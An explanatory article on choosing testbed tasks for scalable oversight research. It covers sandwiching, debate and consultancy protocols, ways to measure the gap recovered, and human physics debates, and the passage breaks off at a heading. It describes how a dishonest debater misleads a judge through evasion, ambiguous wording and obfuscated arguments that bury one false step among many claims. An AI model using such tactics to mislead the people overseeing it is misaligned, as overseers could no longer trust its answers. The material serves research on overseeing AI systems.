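# What makes a good testbed task for scalable oversight research

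## Why oversight methods are tested on stand-in tasks

Scalable oversight is the problem of reliably supervising AI systems on tasks that the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Supervision here means the feedback a system learns from, such as a mark of right or wrong, a preference between two answers, or a note on what is wrong with one of them. Developers commonly train language models (AI systems that produce text) with reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict these judgments, and the first model learns to produce outputs that the second scores highly. This works only to the extent that people can tell good outputs from bad ones. Researchers have proposed several methods to help people supervise tasks they cannot fully check alone, and they test these methods on stand-in tasks called testbeds, such as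 exam questions or puzzles, where the experimenter knows the right answer and the supervisor does not.

Barnes, Christiano and colleagues illustrate the problem with a hypothetical physicist in *Writeup*, an account of experiments at the AI company OpenAI in 2019. An employer who knows no physics hires the physicist to answer questions and pays according to how good the answers look. Careful and lazy answers may look much the same to the employer, so the physicist has no reason to take care, and a wrong answer with a pleasing explanation may earn the most. Ratings from laypeople would give an AI system with superhuman knowledge of physics the same bad incentive. Cruder versions of the problem had already occurred by 2019. In one case, a simulated agent learned the wrong behaviour because it resembled the right one in the two-dimensional video clip that human raters watched.

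Not every task has this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts with tasks that people can do themselves, such as labelling a picture, which a model can learn by imitation. Making a simulated robot do a backflip is harder to demonstrate, but anyone can recognise a backflip, so a model can learn from people's ratings. The problem arises when a person can neither produce the answer nor judge it, because it is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle to spot.

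Oversight methods meant for tasks that people cannot supervise directly are hard to test. Testing one requires comparing the supervisor's verdicts with the right answers, but nobody has those for the questions that matter most. Where someone does have the answers, that person could supervise the model directly, and the method is not needed. In the post *evaluating oversight robustness with incentivized reward*, researchers from the MATS training programme call direct study of the real tasks infeasible for this reason. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) wrote that oversight techniques were often "both unnecessary and cumbersome" on the AI systems of their day.

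### Sandwiching

Researchers usually test oversight methods on a task that the supervisor cannot check but somebody else can, and they don't involve that other person until the end. Ajeya Cotra proposed this approach in 2021 for tasks such as giving advice, which have no simple scoring rule, and Bowman and colleagues developed it into an experimental design. Cotra called it "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people.

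The non-experts understand what the task asks for and want it done well, but lack some skill or knowledge they need to do it reliably or to check the model's work. The model has most or all of the skill and knowledge required but does not reliably use it. Bowman and colleagues call such a model misaligned in a narrow sense, meaning that it performs badly when simply asked but would perform well after a modest intervention, such as a little further training on good examples. The experts can do the whole task, but their only role is to score the result. The non-experts are not allowed to get help from them or consult anything they have written.

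Bowman and colleagues illustrate this with medical advice, an example they take from Cotra. A language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of outdated or debunked research and uninformed social media posts. The task is for a group of people with no medical training to get only sound advice from the model, without consulting a clinician or a textbook. They might, for instance, ask the same question in many ways and accept only the answers that stay the same and come with sensible reasons. Clinicians would then read the advice and judge how well the group had done.

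A full programme of this kind runs in two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep trying to align the model until they are satisfied with it. The experts then compare its behaviour with that of a model trained under their own careful supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight method and repeat the inner loop until they can say whether any method of that type is good enough, how often it fails and how much harm the failures would do. The aim is a method that succeeds in the inner loop on the first attempt, because there would be no experts to correct a superhuman system afterwards.

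That last step is an extrapolation. The speaker in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* reasons that if a method lifts non-experts to the level of experts, that is evidence that experts using the same method would perform reliably beyond their own level. This evidence is indirect. The MATS researchers want anyone who claims that a sandwiching result will carry over to the real task to say which weakness of the supervisor the method makes up for, and why it would make up for the same weakness there.

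Few experiments use the complete design. Bowman and colleagues relaxed it in two ways for their own first trial, which was meant to show that suitable tasks existed. First, participants could talk to the model but could not inspect or retrain it. This rules out many possible oversight strategies, but Bowman and colleagues argue that a success would count for nearly as much, because a team that can reliably get good answers from a model can use them to retrain it. Second, they replaced the experts with an answer key, which is possible when the task consists of, say, multiple-choice questions with published answers. Without the experts, researchers don't learn how well an expert supervisor would have done with the same model.

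Other researchers have changed who fills the remaining roles. Barnes and colleagues had knowledgeable people stand in for the AI. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, replaced the non-experts with weaker language models, which is cheaper and makes experiments much faster. Researchers still use experts to score results mostly when there is no answer key. For example, in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), a non-expert guides a model in drafting a product requirements document, and experts evaluate how closely the draft matches what the user wanted.

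### Debate, consultancy and critique

A protocol is a set of rules for how a supervisor gets help judging an answer. The judge is the person or weaker model that has to decide.

Irving and colleagues describe debate as a zero-sum game in which two debaters see a question, give rival answers, and take turns making short statements before the judge names a winner. In their example, the question is where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge never sees a full list of considerations, but each debater has a reason to bring up whatever the other would prefer to leave out. The method depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and colleagues accept may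 be true in some settings and false in others.

"AI Safety via Debate" offers a mathematical analogy for why debate might let a judge settle harder questions than judging alone. Suppose the judge is an algorithm that must finish in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. If it only checks a proposed solution, it can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify. If two perfect players debate in front of it, it can settle every problem in PSPACE, which contains all of NP and also problems such as perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go. Because human judges are not algorithms and debaters are not perfect, experiments are needed to test whether debate has this advantage in practice. In most of these experiments, unlike in the original game, the experimenter assigns the debaters one right answer and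 one wrong answer, so someone always has to defend the wrong one.

Debate is usually compared with consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced to find out what the opponent in a debate contributes. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer, and the judge asks questions and then decides. The experimenter assigns the adviser the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time, and the judge doesn't know which. Michael and colleagues describe this as a worst-case version of RLHF, in which a person also faces one source that knows more and may not be honest. It is harsh because a model trained by RLHF may well be right more than half the time. Kenton and colleagues suspect for the same reason that consultancy is easy for debate to beat, so they also have the judge answer without help.

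A critique is a written account of what is wrong with an answer, given to help the judge. The critic does not have to defend an alternative. The MATS researchers built a small example on the party game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to certain words on the table and away from others. Their critic model points to a forbidden word that, it claims, the partner would pick before one of the intended ones. The judge then has to check only a few such claims and can skip the other forbidden words. A critique can be mistaken, so a critique of the critique may follow, and Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by continuing that series to its end. Critique and debate are therefore not sharply distinct. The MATS researchers regard their critique protocol as roughly a one-turn debate, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) uses "debate"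 for a critique turn in which nobody has an assigned side.

### Two ways to put the judge at a disadvantage

An experiment tests an oversight method only if the judge knows less than the model or reasons less well. Experimenters create this gap in two different ways.

Researchers can create an information gap by hiding material from the judge or limiting the time to read it. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used questions about short stories that only the debaters had read, with judges who were "otherwise as capable". The experimenter controls such a gap exactly, but debaters can close it just by talking. Michael and colleagues gave the judge a small penalty for each extra round in their similar set-up, because debaters with unlimited turns could end up quoting the whole story.

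A capability gap is a difference in knowledge or reasoning skill between judge and model when both see the same material. Kenton and colleagues argue that experiments should include such gaps, because superhuman systems will probably differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge, whereas a judge who hasn't seen a page is only "artificially" limited. This seems right, since a judge who could follow every step if given the text has an easier task than one who has the text and cannot follow it. But a capability gap is much harder to measure than a gap in access to information. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and adviser, with less capable models and people from outside the relevant fields as judges. Their evidence that the debater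 was stronger than the model judges was its higher scores on standard benchmarks, a measure they call limited. Their questions concern little-known developments in science and technology and have a simple structure, so the gap they test is mostly in knowledge rather than in reasoning about familiar things.

### Ground truth, floor and ceiling

Ground truth is the set of right answers, which the experimenter must know independently of the protocol. If these answers came from the debaters or the judges' verdicts, the experiment would be circular. The judges must not already know the answers, because then, as Carro and colleagues note, a correct verdict might not be a result of the debate.

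The floor is the judge's accuracy without help. Khan and colleagues measured it by showing judges only the question and the possible answers. With two options, random guessing gives 50 per cent. A floor well above that suggests that the answers are guessable, or that the questions were in the training data of a model acting as judge. Carro and colleagues instead asked each judge for an answer before and after the debate. About half of their human judges started with the right general belief about the topic, so the researchers could count how many people a debate led away from a correct view, as well as how many it led to one.

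The ceiling is the accuracy that a judge reaches with full expertise or full access to the material. If the experimenter has hidden a text, they can easily measure the ceiling by giving a judge that text. If the gap is in capability, there is no text to give, and Kenton and colleagues could run their full-access comparison only on the tasks that came with an article. On other tasks, real experts have to set the ceiling, but the answer-key version of sandwiching does not include them.

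Between them, floor and ceiling give a scale on which to place a protocol. The gap recovered is the share of the distance that it closes:

gap recovered = (accuracy with the protocol − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

In a hypothetical experiment where judges score 50 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the full text, a protocol that raises their score to 80 per cent recovers three quarters of the gap. If the judges had scored 75 per cent alone, the same 80 per cent would recover only a third of it. When the scores with and without the full text are nearly equal, even an excellent protocol can barely improve on the lower one.

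### One dataset, several testbeds

A testbed is therefore more than a set of questions. It combines a task with participants, restrictions and a source of right answers, and changing any of these creates a new testbed. The datasets QuALITY and GPQA, for example, become testbeds only when researchers choose the participants and restrictions. QuALITY contains multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, and an educated reader with enough time can usually answer them. GPQA contains very difficult science questions.

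| Dataset | Experiment | Judge | Source of help | What puts the judge at a disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Bowman and colleagues | People | A chat assistant | Five minutes for a story that takes 15 to 30 to read |
| QuALITY | Michael and colleagues | People | Human or AI debaters, or a single adviser | No access to the story beyond quoted excerpts |
| QuALITY | Khan and colleagues | People and language models | AI debaters, or a single adviser | No access to the story beyond quoted excerpts |
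| GPQA | Kenton and colleagues | Language models | AI debaters, or a single adviser | An article that explains the answer, which only the advising side can read |
| GPQA | Kenton and colleagues | Language models | AI debaters, or a single adviser | A weaker model as judge, with no article for anyone |

The questions in QuALITY are not especially hard, and they would hardly test oversight of people without the time limit or the hidden story. The two GPQA testbeds are useful as a pair because they draw on the same dataset. If debate helps the judge in one but not the other, the hidden article is a likelier explanation than the subject matter.

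## The criteria researchers have proposed

The main lists of criteria for a testbed task date from 2019 to 2022. They differ partly because the researchers who wrote them had different experiments in mind. Some wanted people to debate one another in front of a judge, and others wanted non-experts to get good work out of an actual language model.

### Tasks for debates between people

Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, proposed experiments in which people play both debaters as well as the judge, because no AI system of the time could debate in ordinary language. The point of each experiment is to find out whether the winning strategy, for a given task and judge, is an honest one. They listed nine things to look for in a task:

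1. The experimenters know the true answer from some source other than the debate.
2. The false answer is plausible, and the judge does not know the true one beforehand. Otherwise the honest debater wins however poor the judge is.
3. The debaters know more than the judge. If they don't, direct questions are enough and nobody needs a debate.
4. A conclusive argument is too long to fit into the debate. A debater who can write out a full proof has no need to respond to the opponent.
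5. The judge can check some of the facts. Nobody can usefully debate a coin toss that both debaters saw and the judge did not.
6. Liars do not give themselves away through tone of voice, eye contact or the time they take to make something up, since an AI might show none of these signs.
7. There are enough questions, judges and debaters for a statistically significant result.
8. Optionally, the task brings out a known bias, such as racial prejudice or a common mistake about probability, so that experimenters can see whether debate weakens the bias or amplifies it.
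9. Ideally, the task resembles real questions in fields such as science, mathematics or ethics.

Irving and Askell doubted that one experiment could meet all nine conditions. Even the first two are hard to meet together, because the question must be easy enough for somebody to know the answer but hard enough that the judge does not.

Their own prototype does well on most of the list but can still be a poor test. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One argues for the right animal and the other for the wrong one, and both can draw rectangles to mark where they claim an ear or a paw is. At the end, each may reveal a single pixel. In informal games the honest debater usually won by narrowing the dispute to smaller and smaller regions, until one pixel exposed the lie. The game has an endless supply of questions with certain answers, and a full argument would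 be a huge list of pixels. But a judge can ruin it by giving each debater fifteen seconds to name as many details of the picture as possible. The honest debater can describe the photograph, while a human liar has to invent details quickly. A win of that kind would be little evidence of how the game would go with an AI trained to lie fluently.

Irving and Askell also tried a few debates on theoretical computer science, with experts as debaters and a layperson as judge. To hide signs of lying, they kept conversation with the judge to a minimum and planned to show the written transcript to other judges. The liar won the first debate. The judge had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater didn't know to correct the mistake. In the second debate, they let a judge ask questions throughout but still showed the finished transcript to separate judges.

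Barnes and colleagues drew up a shorter list during their experiments at OpenAI, after trying several subjects and settling on short physics puzzles. They wanted questions that smart, attentive judges often get wrong and debaters reliably get right. The experimenters also had to understand the problem well enough to tell which claims in a debate were false and how the parts of an argument supported each other. They avoided questions that a single insight could settle, because they were more interested in answers that depend on several lines of reasoning. They also avoided questions that needed much formal mathematics, because they were already fairly confident that debate would work there and wanted to study looser kinds of reasoning.

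Barnes and colleagues drew their last two conditions from questions that had not worked. One was about the odd behaviour of a slinky, a toy made from a loose spring. Videos showed clearly what happens, but neither the debaters nor the experimenters could easily find a convincing explanation. A debater who can only report an observation gives the judge no reasoning to examine, so the researchers wanted debaters whose answers rested on understanding. Other questions looked promising until somebody tried to write the dishonest side and found a reasonable case for it, because the question left something unspecified. The sixth condition is therefore that anyone who understands the problem can see that it has one right answer.

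### Tasks for sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Cotra (2021) wanted cases where a model seems to have more skill or knowledge than people can easily get it to use. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, is not a good case, even though it plays better than any person and even top players probably could not recognise some of its moves as good. The rules of Go determine who has won, and that signal is enough to train the program to its full ability without a human judging its moves.

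Cotra preferred what she called fuzzy tasks, for which nobody can write down a simple and adequate training signal. Her examples include giving health advice, summarising research and telling stories. She thought a project "counts" less when the signal is more obvious. In her view, driving mostly fails this test because measures such as the distance to other cars and the smoothness of acceleration are probably enough to train a good driver. She also expected worthwhile projects to need human feedback and to produce something useful. She suspected that if the result has no value, the alignment problem was probably not hard enough to be good practice.

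Her proposed sandwiching experiments illustrate such tasks. In one, people who cannot program would try to train a coding model as well as software engineers could. In another, people who know little economics or physics would try to train a model to write long answers in those fields as well as experts could. In a third, people who speak only English or only French would supervise a translation model, perhaps using a dictionary, and try to match the results of bilingual supervisors.

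*Fuzzy* has since taken on a stricter meaning. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) defines hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks as those without clear evaluation criteria "for which human judgement is systematically flawed". Some of these tasks arise when developers assess the safety of a new AI agent, for example by estimating the probability that it is secretly working against them. The condition about flawed judgement matters because an experimenter can get close to the truth by averaging many ratings only if people's errors are random. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all lean the same way, and experts may share those errors.

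A follow-up to Cotra's post, on the AI Alignment Forum in the same year, broke the idea into four requirements. The task needs an "aligned metric", a score that reflects what people actually want and rests on expert judgement or another source of truth. The model must be able to outperform the people who train it. The task must also have headroom, so that ordinary training methods fall well short of the best possible score, mainly because they reward the wrong thing and not because the model is too weak. Finally, the researchers need a natural approach, preferably a simple one, that they expect to beat the ordinary methods.

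The same post rates a sample project on each requirement. A model answers questions about a document that nearly fills its input limit, while the people training it see only snippets of about 200 tokens, or very roughly 150 words. The metric gets five out of five, since people who read the whole document can tell whether an answer is right. The model gets three, because it is superhuman only compared with people who are artificially restricted, and because it might fail on questions that require piecing together many passages. Headroom gets two, because an oversight method might have little to improve. A model trained on documents short enough for people to read might already do nearly as well on long ones, and simply making the model larger would probably help. The plan of attack gets four, because one model could find the best evidence for an answer and another could check whether the evidence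 supports it.

### Five working criteria

The lists overlap a good deal, and most of their content fits under five working criteria. A good testbed has an expertise gap that experimenters can measure and ground truth they can trust. Experimenters can see when a protocol fails and find out why. Current models can do the task well enough for the protocol to have a chance of working. The task also resembles the work that people will need to supervise in future.

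Some of the older conditions matter less than they did. For instance, an AI debater has no tone of voice to reveal that it is defending the wrong answer. But a model trained to be honest may concede when an experimenter assigns it the wrong answer, and the judge then gets the question right without having weighed any argument. Irving and Askell's condition is that the false answer be plausible, but in practice the debater must also be willing and able to argue for it.

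### Measuring the gap

Bowman and colleagues set two conditions for their first sandwiching trial. Careful participants had to do poorly on their own, and the same people had to improve substantially when they could talk to the model. Choosing a difficult subject does not guarantee the first condition, because some participants may already have the relevant skill. The trial recruited five people for each of two tasks. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions, one person scored 84 per cent without help, against 57 per cent for the other four. On QuALITY, which had a five-minute limit, one scored 89 per cent, against 49 per cent for the others. Both high scorers did better alone than the model's best result, so Bowman and colleagues left them out of the analysis. This was reasonable, since they could not stand in for supervisors who know less than the model. Screening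 participants on separate questions would be better, because removing the best scorer afterwards also lowers the measured unaided score a little.

The width of the gap largely determines what an experiment costs. Measured accuracy varies by chance, and the experimenter needs enough judgements to tell a real improvement from luck. A common standard allows a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference where none exists, and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the expected size. If p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies being compared, the number of judgements needed in each condition is roughly

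n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 follows from the two chosen percentages. The difference between the accuracies is squared, so halving it makes the experiment about four times as large. In each of the following invented testbeds, the protocol recovers exactly half the gap (in the first, 20 of the 40 points):

| Floor | Ceiling | Accuracy with the protocol | Judgements needed per condition |
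|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 70% | about 90 |
| 70% | 90% | 80% | about 290 |
| 75% | 85% | 80% | about 1,090 |

The protocol is equally good in all three testbeds by this measure, but the last needs twelve times as many judgements as the first. Barnes and colleagues gave their judges up to ten minutes for each debate. At that rate, two conditions would take up to 30 hours of judging in the first testbed and over 360 in the last, not counting the debaters' time.

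A narrow gap also makes it hard to estimate the share of the gap recovered. If an experimenter collects 100 judgements with the protocol and knows the floor and ceiling exactly, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about a quarter to about three quarters in the first testbed. In the last, the interval runs from below zero to well above one.

These figures assume that the judgements are independent, which they often are not. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, all five participants on a task answered the same 100 questions. That gives 500 answers, but an unusual batch of questions would affect every participant. To show that a protocol works on a type of question in general, an experimenter needs many different questions, not just many answers to a few.

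Barnes and colleagues originally planned statistical comparisons of this sort, using crowd workers as judges. The two baselines were the judge's answer before seeing any argument and the answer after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. They gave up the plan when even very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably reach the right answer. They instead aimed for judges to be right more than 90 per cent of the time, which is faster to check. A protocol with a true success rate of 70 per cent would get 18 or more debates right out of 20 only about 4 per cent of the time, so a small trial can expose most bad protocols. The target is useful only if judges score much lower without the protocol, because passing 90 per cent shows little if they already score 88 per cent alone.

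### Judges who can use the help

A wide gap is easy to measure, but experimenters can make it too wide. Irving and Askell suspected that debate helps a judge reach better answers only if the judge is above some threshold of ability and can follow arguments they could not have thought of. A less able judge would fall for misleading arguments, and debate would amplify the judge's weaknesses. They described this as only an intuition and warned that the threshold might differ from question to question.

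Experiments with recent models fit the idea fairly well. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, debate improved on the baselines in code and logic tasks once the judge was capable enough. This held for Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as judge, for Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3 Flash, and for a large Qwen3.5 model with a smaller one. Some of the judges that did not benefit summarised the critic's reasoning without really engaging with it. The others were already as good as the critic at telling right answers from wrong ones, so they had little to gain.

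The judge's ability therefore has to fall within a range. Choosing a weaker judge widens the gap and reduces the number of judgements needed, but the judge may then be unable to use the help. In that case, a disappointing result would reflect the judge's limitations more than those of debate.

The range also moves as models improve. In 2021 Cotra thought that models might still be too weak to debate or to give human evaluators useful help, and suggested working on simpler human-feedback projects until models improved. Debaters' weakness is now less of an obstacle, at least on the code and logic tasks above. But when a newer model replaces an older one as judge, the floor rises and the gap on a given set of questions shrinks. Human judges don't improve in this way, but a model may overtake the experts who score it, and sandwiching requires experts who are better at the task than the model.

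### Failures that point to a cause

A protocol may fail a test for reasons unrelated to oversight, such as an ambiguous question, a model that doesn't know the answer, or a careless judge. Several of the criteria are meant to rule these explanations out. Barnes and colleagues looked for questions that were "the easiest thing that should work but doesn't". A failure on a question that seems manageable has fewer possible causes than a failure on a very difficult one, so the experimenters have a better chance of finding the step responsible.

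The requirement for headroom has a weaker and a stronger form, both with the same purpose. In the weaker form, a larger model does somewhat better under ordinary training, but much better performance is possible at the same size. In the stronger form, larger models do no better at all, or remain far from the best possible score however capable they become. A simple lack of ability then cannot explain the shortfall, so the cause is probably what people are rewarding.

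Bowman's *A Small Negative Result on Debate* (2022) reports an experiment on QuALITY in which readers under a time limit did no better with written arguments for the possible answers than without them. In a comment on the post, Paul Christiano still praised the dataset for "pretty crisp failures" and for being "within striking distance" of the models of the day. He was comparing it with earlier text debates that Barnes had described in the same discussion. In those debates, people argued over whether a story implied something, and often could not say what in the text had convinced them. An honest debater in that position cannot show the judge where the other side goes wrong, and the experimenter cannot easily find the fault either.

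Another commenter asked whether strong arguments for several answers meant that the questions were bad. Bowman replied that people without arguments or a time limit get about 90 per cent of them right. A high ceiling therefore helps to show that the questions have answers people can find, as well as being useful for calculating the gap recovered. It does not show whether the arguments were poor or the readers had too little time to weigh them. Christiano strongly suspected that debates with several turns would do better, which a further experiment can test.

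### Ground truth and realism

The hardest criteria to satisfy together are trustworthy ground truth and resemblance to future work, because the questions that most need oversight have no verified answers. Go is at one extreme, with perfect ground truth and no need for human judgement, while assessing the safety of a new AI agent is near the other.

The usual compromise is an answer key that only the experimenter sees. This works well as long as the key is correct, but it favours questions with short, definite answers. The follow-up to Cotra's post puts less weight on fuzziness than she did, and more on having a reliable metric. But a judge choosing between two answers to an exam question never has to decide what makes an answer good, and that decision may be much of the difficulty in a fuzzy task.

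Language models cost less to use as judges than people do, so researchers can afford to study a task with a narrow gap if it has enough questions. But Cotra wanted human feedback at the centre of the work, and a weaker model may be misled by different things than a person would be. Experiments with model judges are therefore better for screening protocols than for deciding whether people could rely on them.

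Experimenters do not always need a full answer key. For debates between experts, Irving and Askell accepted answers on which both debaters, or most of their field, agree. They called this only approximate truth, but good enough for an informative experiment. Expert agreement is inadequate where the experts are likely to share a mistake, which is the situation the 2026 definition of fuzzy tasks describes.

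They also suggested a test that needs no right answer for any single question. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent about 5,000 résumés to employers, randomly giving each a name that sounded white or African American. The name changed the chance of a reply. Nobody knows which applicants the employers should have called back, but most people agree that the name should make no difference. An experimenter could have judges make the same decisions with and without a debate, and measure how much the name still affects them. This can show whether debate reduces one known bias in a realistic decision, but a judge could pass the test and still choose the wrong applicants for reasons unrelated to the name.

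## Physics puzzles argued by human experts

The first trials of debate had people in every role. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes one round of the cat-or-dog game in which the whole dispute is about an ear. The honest debater marks a long, floppy ear in a hidden photograph of a puppy, and the liar marks part of the same ear and calls it a cat's pointed one. The honest debater answers that the cat's head would then have to be where the photograph shows brick. The liar claims the cat is behind the bricks. The honest debater then marks a patch of even colour where the edge of the bricks would have to run, and the liar resigns. By then the judge has almost nothing left to check. But a judge can skip all of this reasoning by using the trick of demanding details at speed.

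The debates on theoretical computer science went wrong in other ways. In the first, the lay judge misunderstood the question, which was whether the complexity classes P and BPP are probably equal (roughly, whether random choices ever make a slow problem fast). The second, in which Irving and Askell let the judge ask questions, was about how fast a quantum computer can decide whether any input makes a given logic circuit output "true". The liar claimed that it takes about N² steps for a circuit with N inputs, although both debaters believed that the time grows exponentially. After many detours, the honest debater got the liar to commit to an exact rule for updating the quantum state, then showed that the rule broke the law that the probabilities of all outcomes add up to one. Every judge chose the honest side. But nobody had proved the answer, so the experimenters were partly relying on their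 own opinion when they scored the judges.

### Short puzzles and motivated judges

In the second half of 2019, Barnes and colleagues began a longer series of debates at OpenAI, mainly to improve the rules. At first, two debaters took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters, and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, judged the transcripts. The workers tended to rush, even when the researchers screened them for ability. The debates also failed with motivated judges who could question the debaters, so careless judging was not the only problem.

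*Debate update*, a December 2020 report by Barnes and Christiano, describes a screening test for judges who were later recruited through another online service. The test had five critical reasoning questions and a physics quiz much easier than the debate problems. To pass, a judge had to get all five reasoning questions right and at least one physics problem wrong, so those who passed could follow an argument but did not already know the physics.

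Barnes and colleagues aimed for over 90 per cent correct judgements within ten minutes, and wanted everyone involved to feel that the dishonest side was at a fundamental disadvantage. If a set of rules worked reliably, they planned to try to break it with harder questions and more devious liars. If it failed, they would identify the problem, change the rules and run more debates.

The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need a careful grasp of concepts but little calculation, which suited the six properties the team wanted. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the question is whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when the ice melts. It stays the same because floating ice displaces its own weight of water and melts into that same weight of water. The air weighs almost nothing, so the bubble makes no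 difference. Many people find this hard to believe, and an honest debater who understands it can still lose.

### Evasion

In the free-text debates, a liar could often avoid committing to a clear answer. In one debate about the iceberg version of the puzzle, the honest debater asked whether the level would stay the same if the density of the ice varied from place to place. The liar pretended not to understand, asked what "varying" meant, and added a new question to take control of the conversation. Judges lost track of which objections had been answered. Debaters often just repeated the best part of their case in slightly different words. A liar could also break the problem down in a misleading way and then make only true statements within that framework.

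A more attentive judge might not have helped. In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Barnes gave the example of listening to two physicists who each say the other has made a mistake. Unlike the physicists, a listener who knows no physics can't tell which supposed mistake to look into.

Barnes and colleagues therefore made the debaters narrow the dispute themselves. In each round, each side makes an argument of two to four claims, totaling at most 250 characters, and then objects to parts of the other side's argument. A debater can concede an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of the last round wins the debate. The judge may use earlier rounds for context but only has to rule on one narrow claim.

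This leaves the problem of who chooses the claim. If a dishonest debater can choose without penalty, the debate may repeat itself and never reach anything the judge can check. A later version of the rules deducts a small part of a debater's score each time they choose. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is can accept several deductions, because exposing it wins the points back, while a dishonest debater facing a sound argument keeps losing points without finding a mistake to expose.

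### Ambiguity and cross-examination

Once each round was about a single claim, liars began to exploit vague wording. One argued that when air escapes from the iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows. This argument has two steps, that the iceberg displaces more water and that displacing more water makes the tub overflow.

If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement increases, but the total displacement of the ice and air does not, so nothing has to spill. If it means the ice and air together, an increase would cause a spill, but there is no increase. Each step is true on one reading, but no reading makes both true. The liar can wait to see which step the honest debater attacks and then choose the reading that saves it. This trick is hard to explain to a judge in 250 characters, and the judge can't simply punish vagueness because the same limit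 leaves the honest debater no room to be exact.

The remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater can question an imagined copy of their opponent, saved at the moment the opponent made a statement. The copy doesn't know which step is now under attack. The honest debater would ask it whether "the iceberg's displacement" includes the air. If the copy says it means only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from displacement to spilling. If the copy says it includes the air, the honest debater attacks the claim that the displacement increases, since the air escapes and does not sink. If a liar answers at random, repeating the question will produce contradictory answers that the honest debater can show the judge.

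Nobody can copy a human debater, so the researchers designed substitutes. In one, debaters tell each other in advance how they would answer, and if an answer surprises them, they replay the debate from that point. This backtracking depends on good faith, because a losing debater could keep asking to go back. In another, each debater has a teammate who sees the debate only up to the disputed statement and answers in the debater's place.

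Cross-examination seemed to help in practice. In theory, with perfect players, it extends the problems that a polynomial-time judge can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class thought to be larger, which includes problems with exponentially long solutions. But the proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who can always find the flaw in a false argument.

### Obfuscated arguments

That assumption had already failed in a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. Barnes played both sides. Ignoring friction, the pipes had to squirt equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But an argument from Bernoulli's principle, by which pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, led to the opposite answer. Barnes was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the mistake. The honest side could still appeal to perpetual motion,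 but then the judge would have to weigh two large arguments against each other, which the rules were supposed to make unnecessary.

Barnes and Christiano came to see this as a general problem, which they called obfuscated arguments. The liar makes an argument with many steps, only a few of which are wrong. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the mistake is. The honest debater can only say that every step has a small chance of being wrong, but a liar can say the same about a long argument that is sound.

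They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody is known to have factored it, but a computer can quickly show that it isn't prime. Suppose the honest debater reports the result of such a test, with a proof that the test is reliable. The liar replies that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, so it has no prime factors at all. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. A debater who could always tell could find a factor by repeatedly halving the range, in roughly a thousand steps. A debater who guessed at each step would almost certainly end up with a range that contains no factor, and the liar would win.

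Barnes and Christiano do not expect this particular example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain that errors in a short proof are far easier to find than the factors of a huge number, so the liar's failure to find one counts for something. The worry is that a liar can build less suspicious arguments on almost any subject. Their recipe in formal logic shows how. To defend a false conclusion F, the liar picks a statement A that seems as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims:

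1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false. If A is true, claim 2 fails, because F is false, and if A is false, claim 1 fails. The liar can defend each claim by splitting it the same way. Each round of splitting doubles the number of claims but still leaves only one false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, and a judge would have to check 512 of them to have an even chance of finding the false one.

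The physics versions hide the error among plausible claims about forces and energy. Barnes and Christiano wrote such arguments about the iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and saw no easy way to find the flaw without examining every claim. Honest arguments looked uncomfortably similar. The two they wrote out for comparison each had more than 20 claims with less than half of the argument written. A judge often had to be at least 99 per cent confident to side with the honest debater on a final claim, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

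If this is right, a judge can trust an argument only if it is short enough for a search to find any flaw, or robust enough to hold up despite a few flaws. In complexity terms, limiting the debaters to polynomial time reduces the class of problems that debate can settle from NEXP to MA. In MA, one party writes out a full proof and the judge verifies it quickly using random choices. A debate then has little advantage over having both sides write out their whole argument and checking every step.

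### Why the experiments moved away from people

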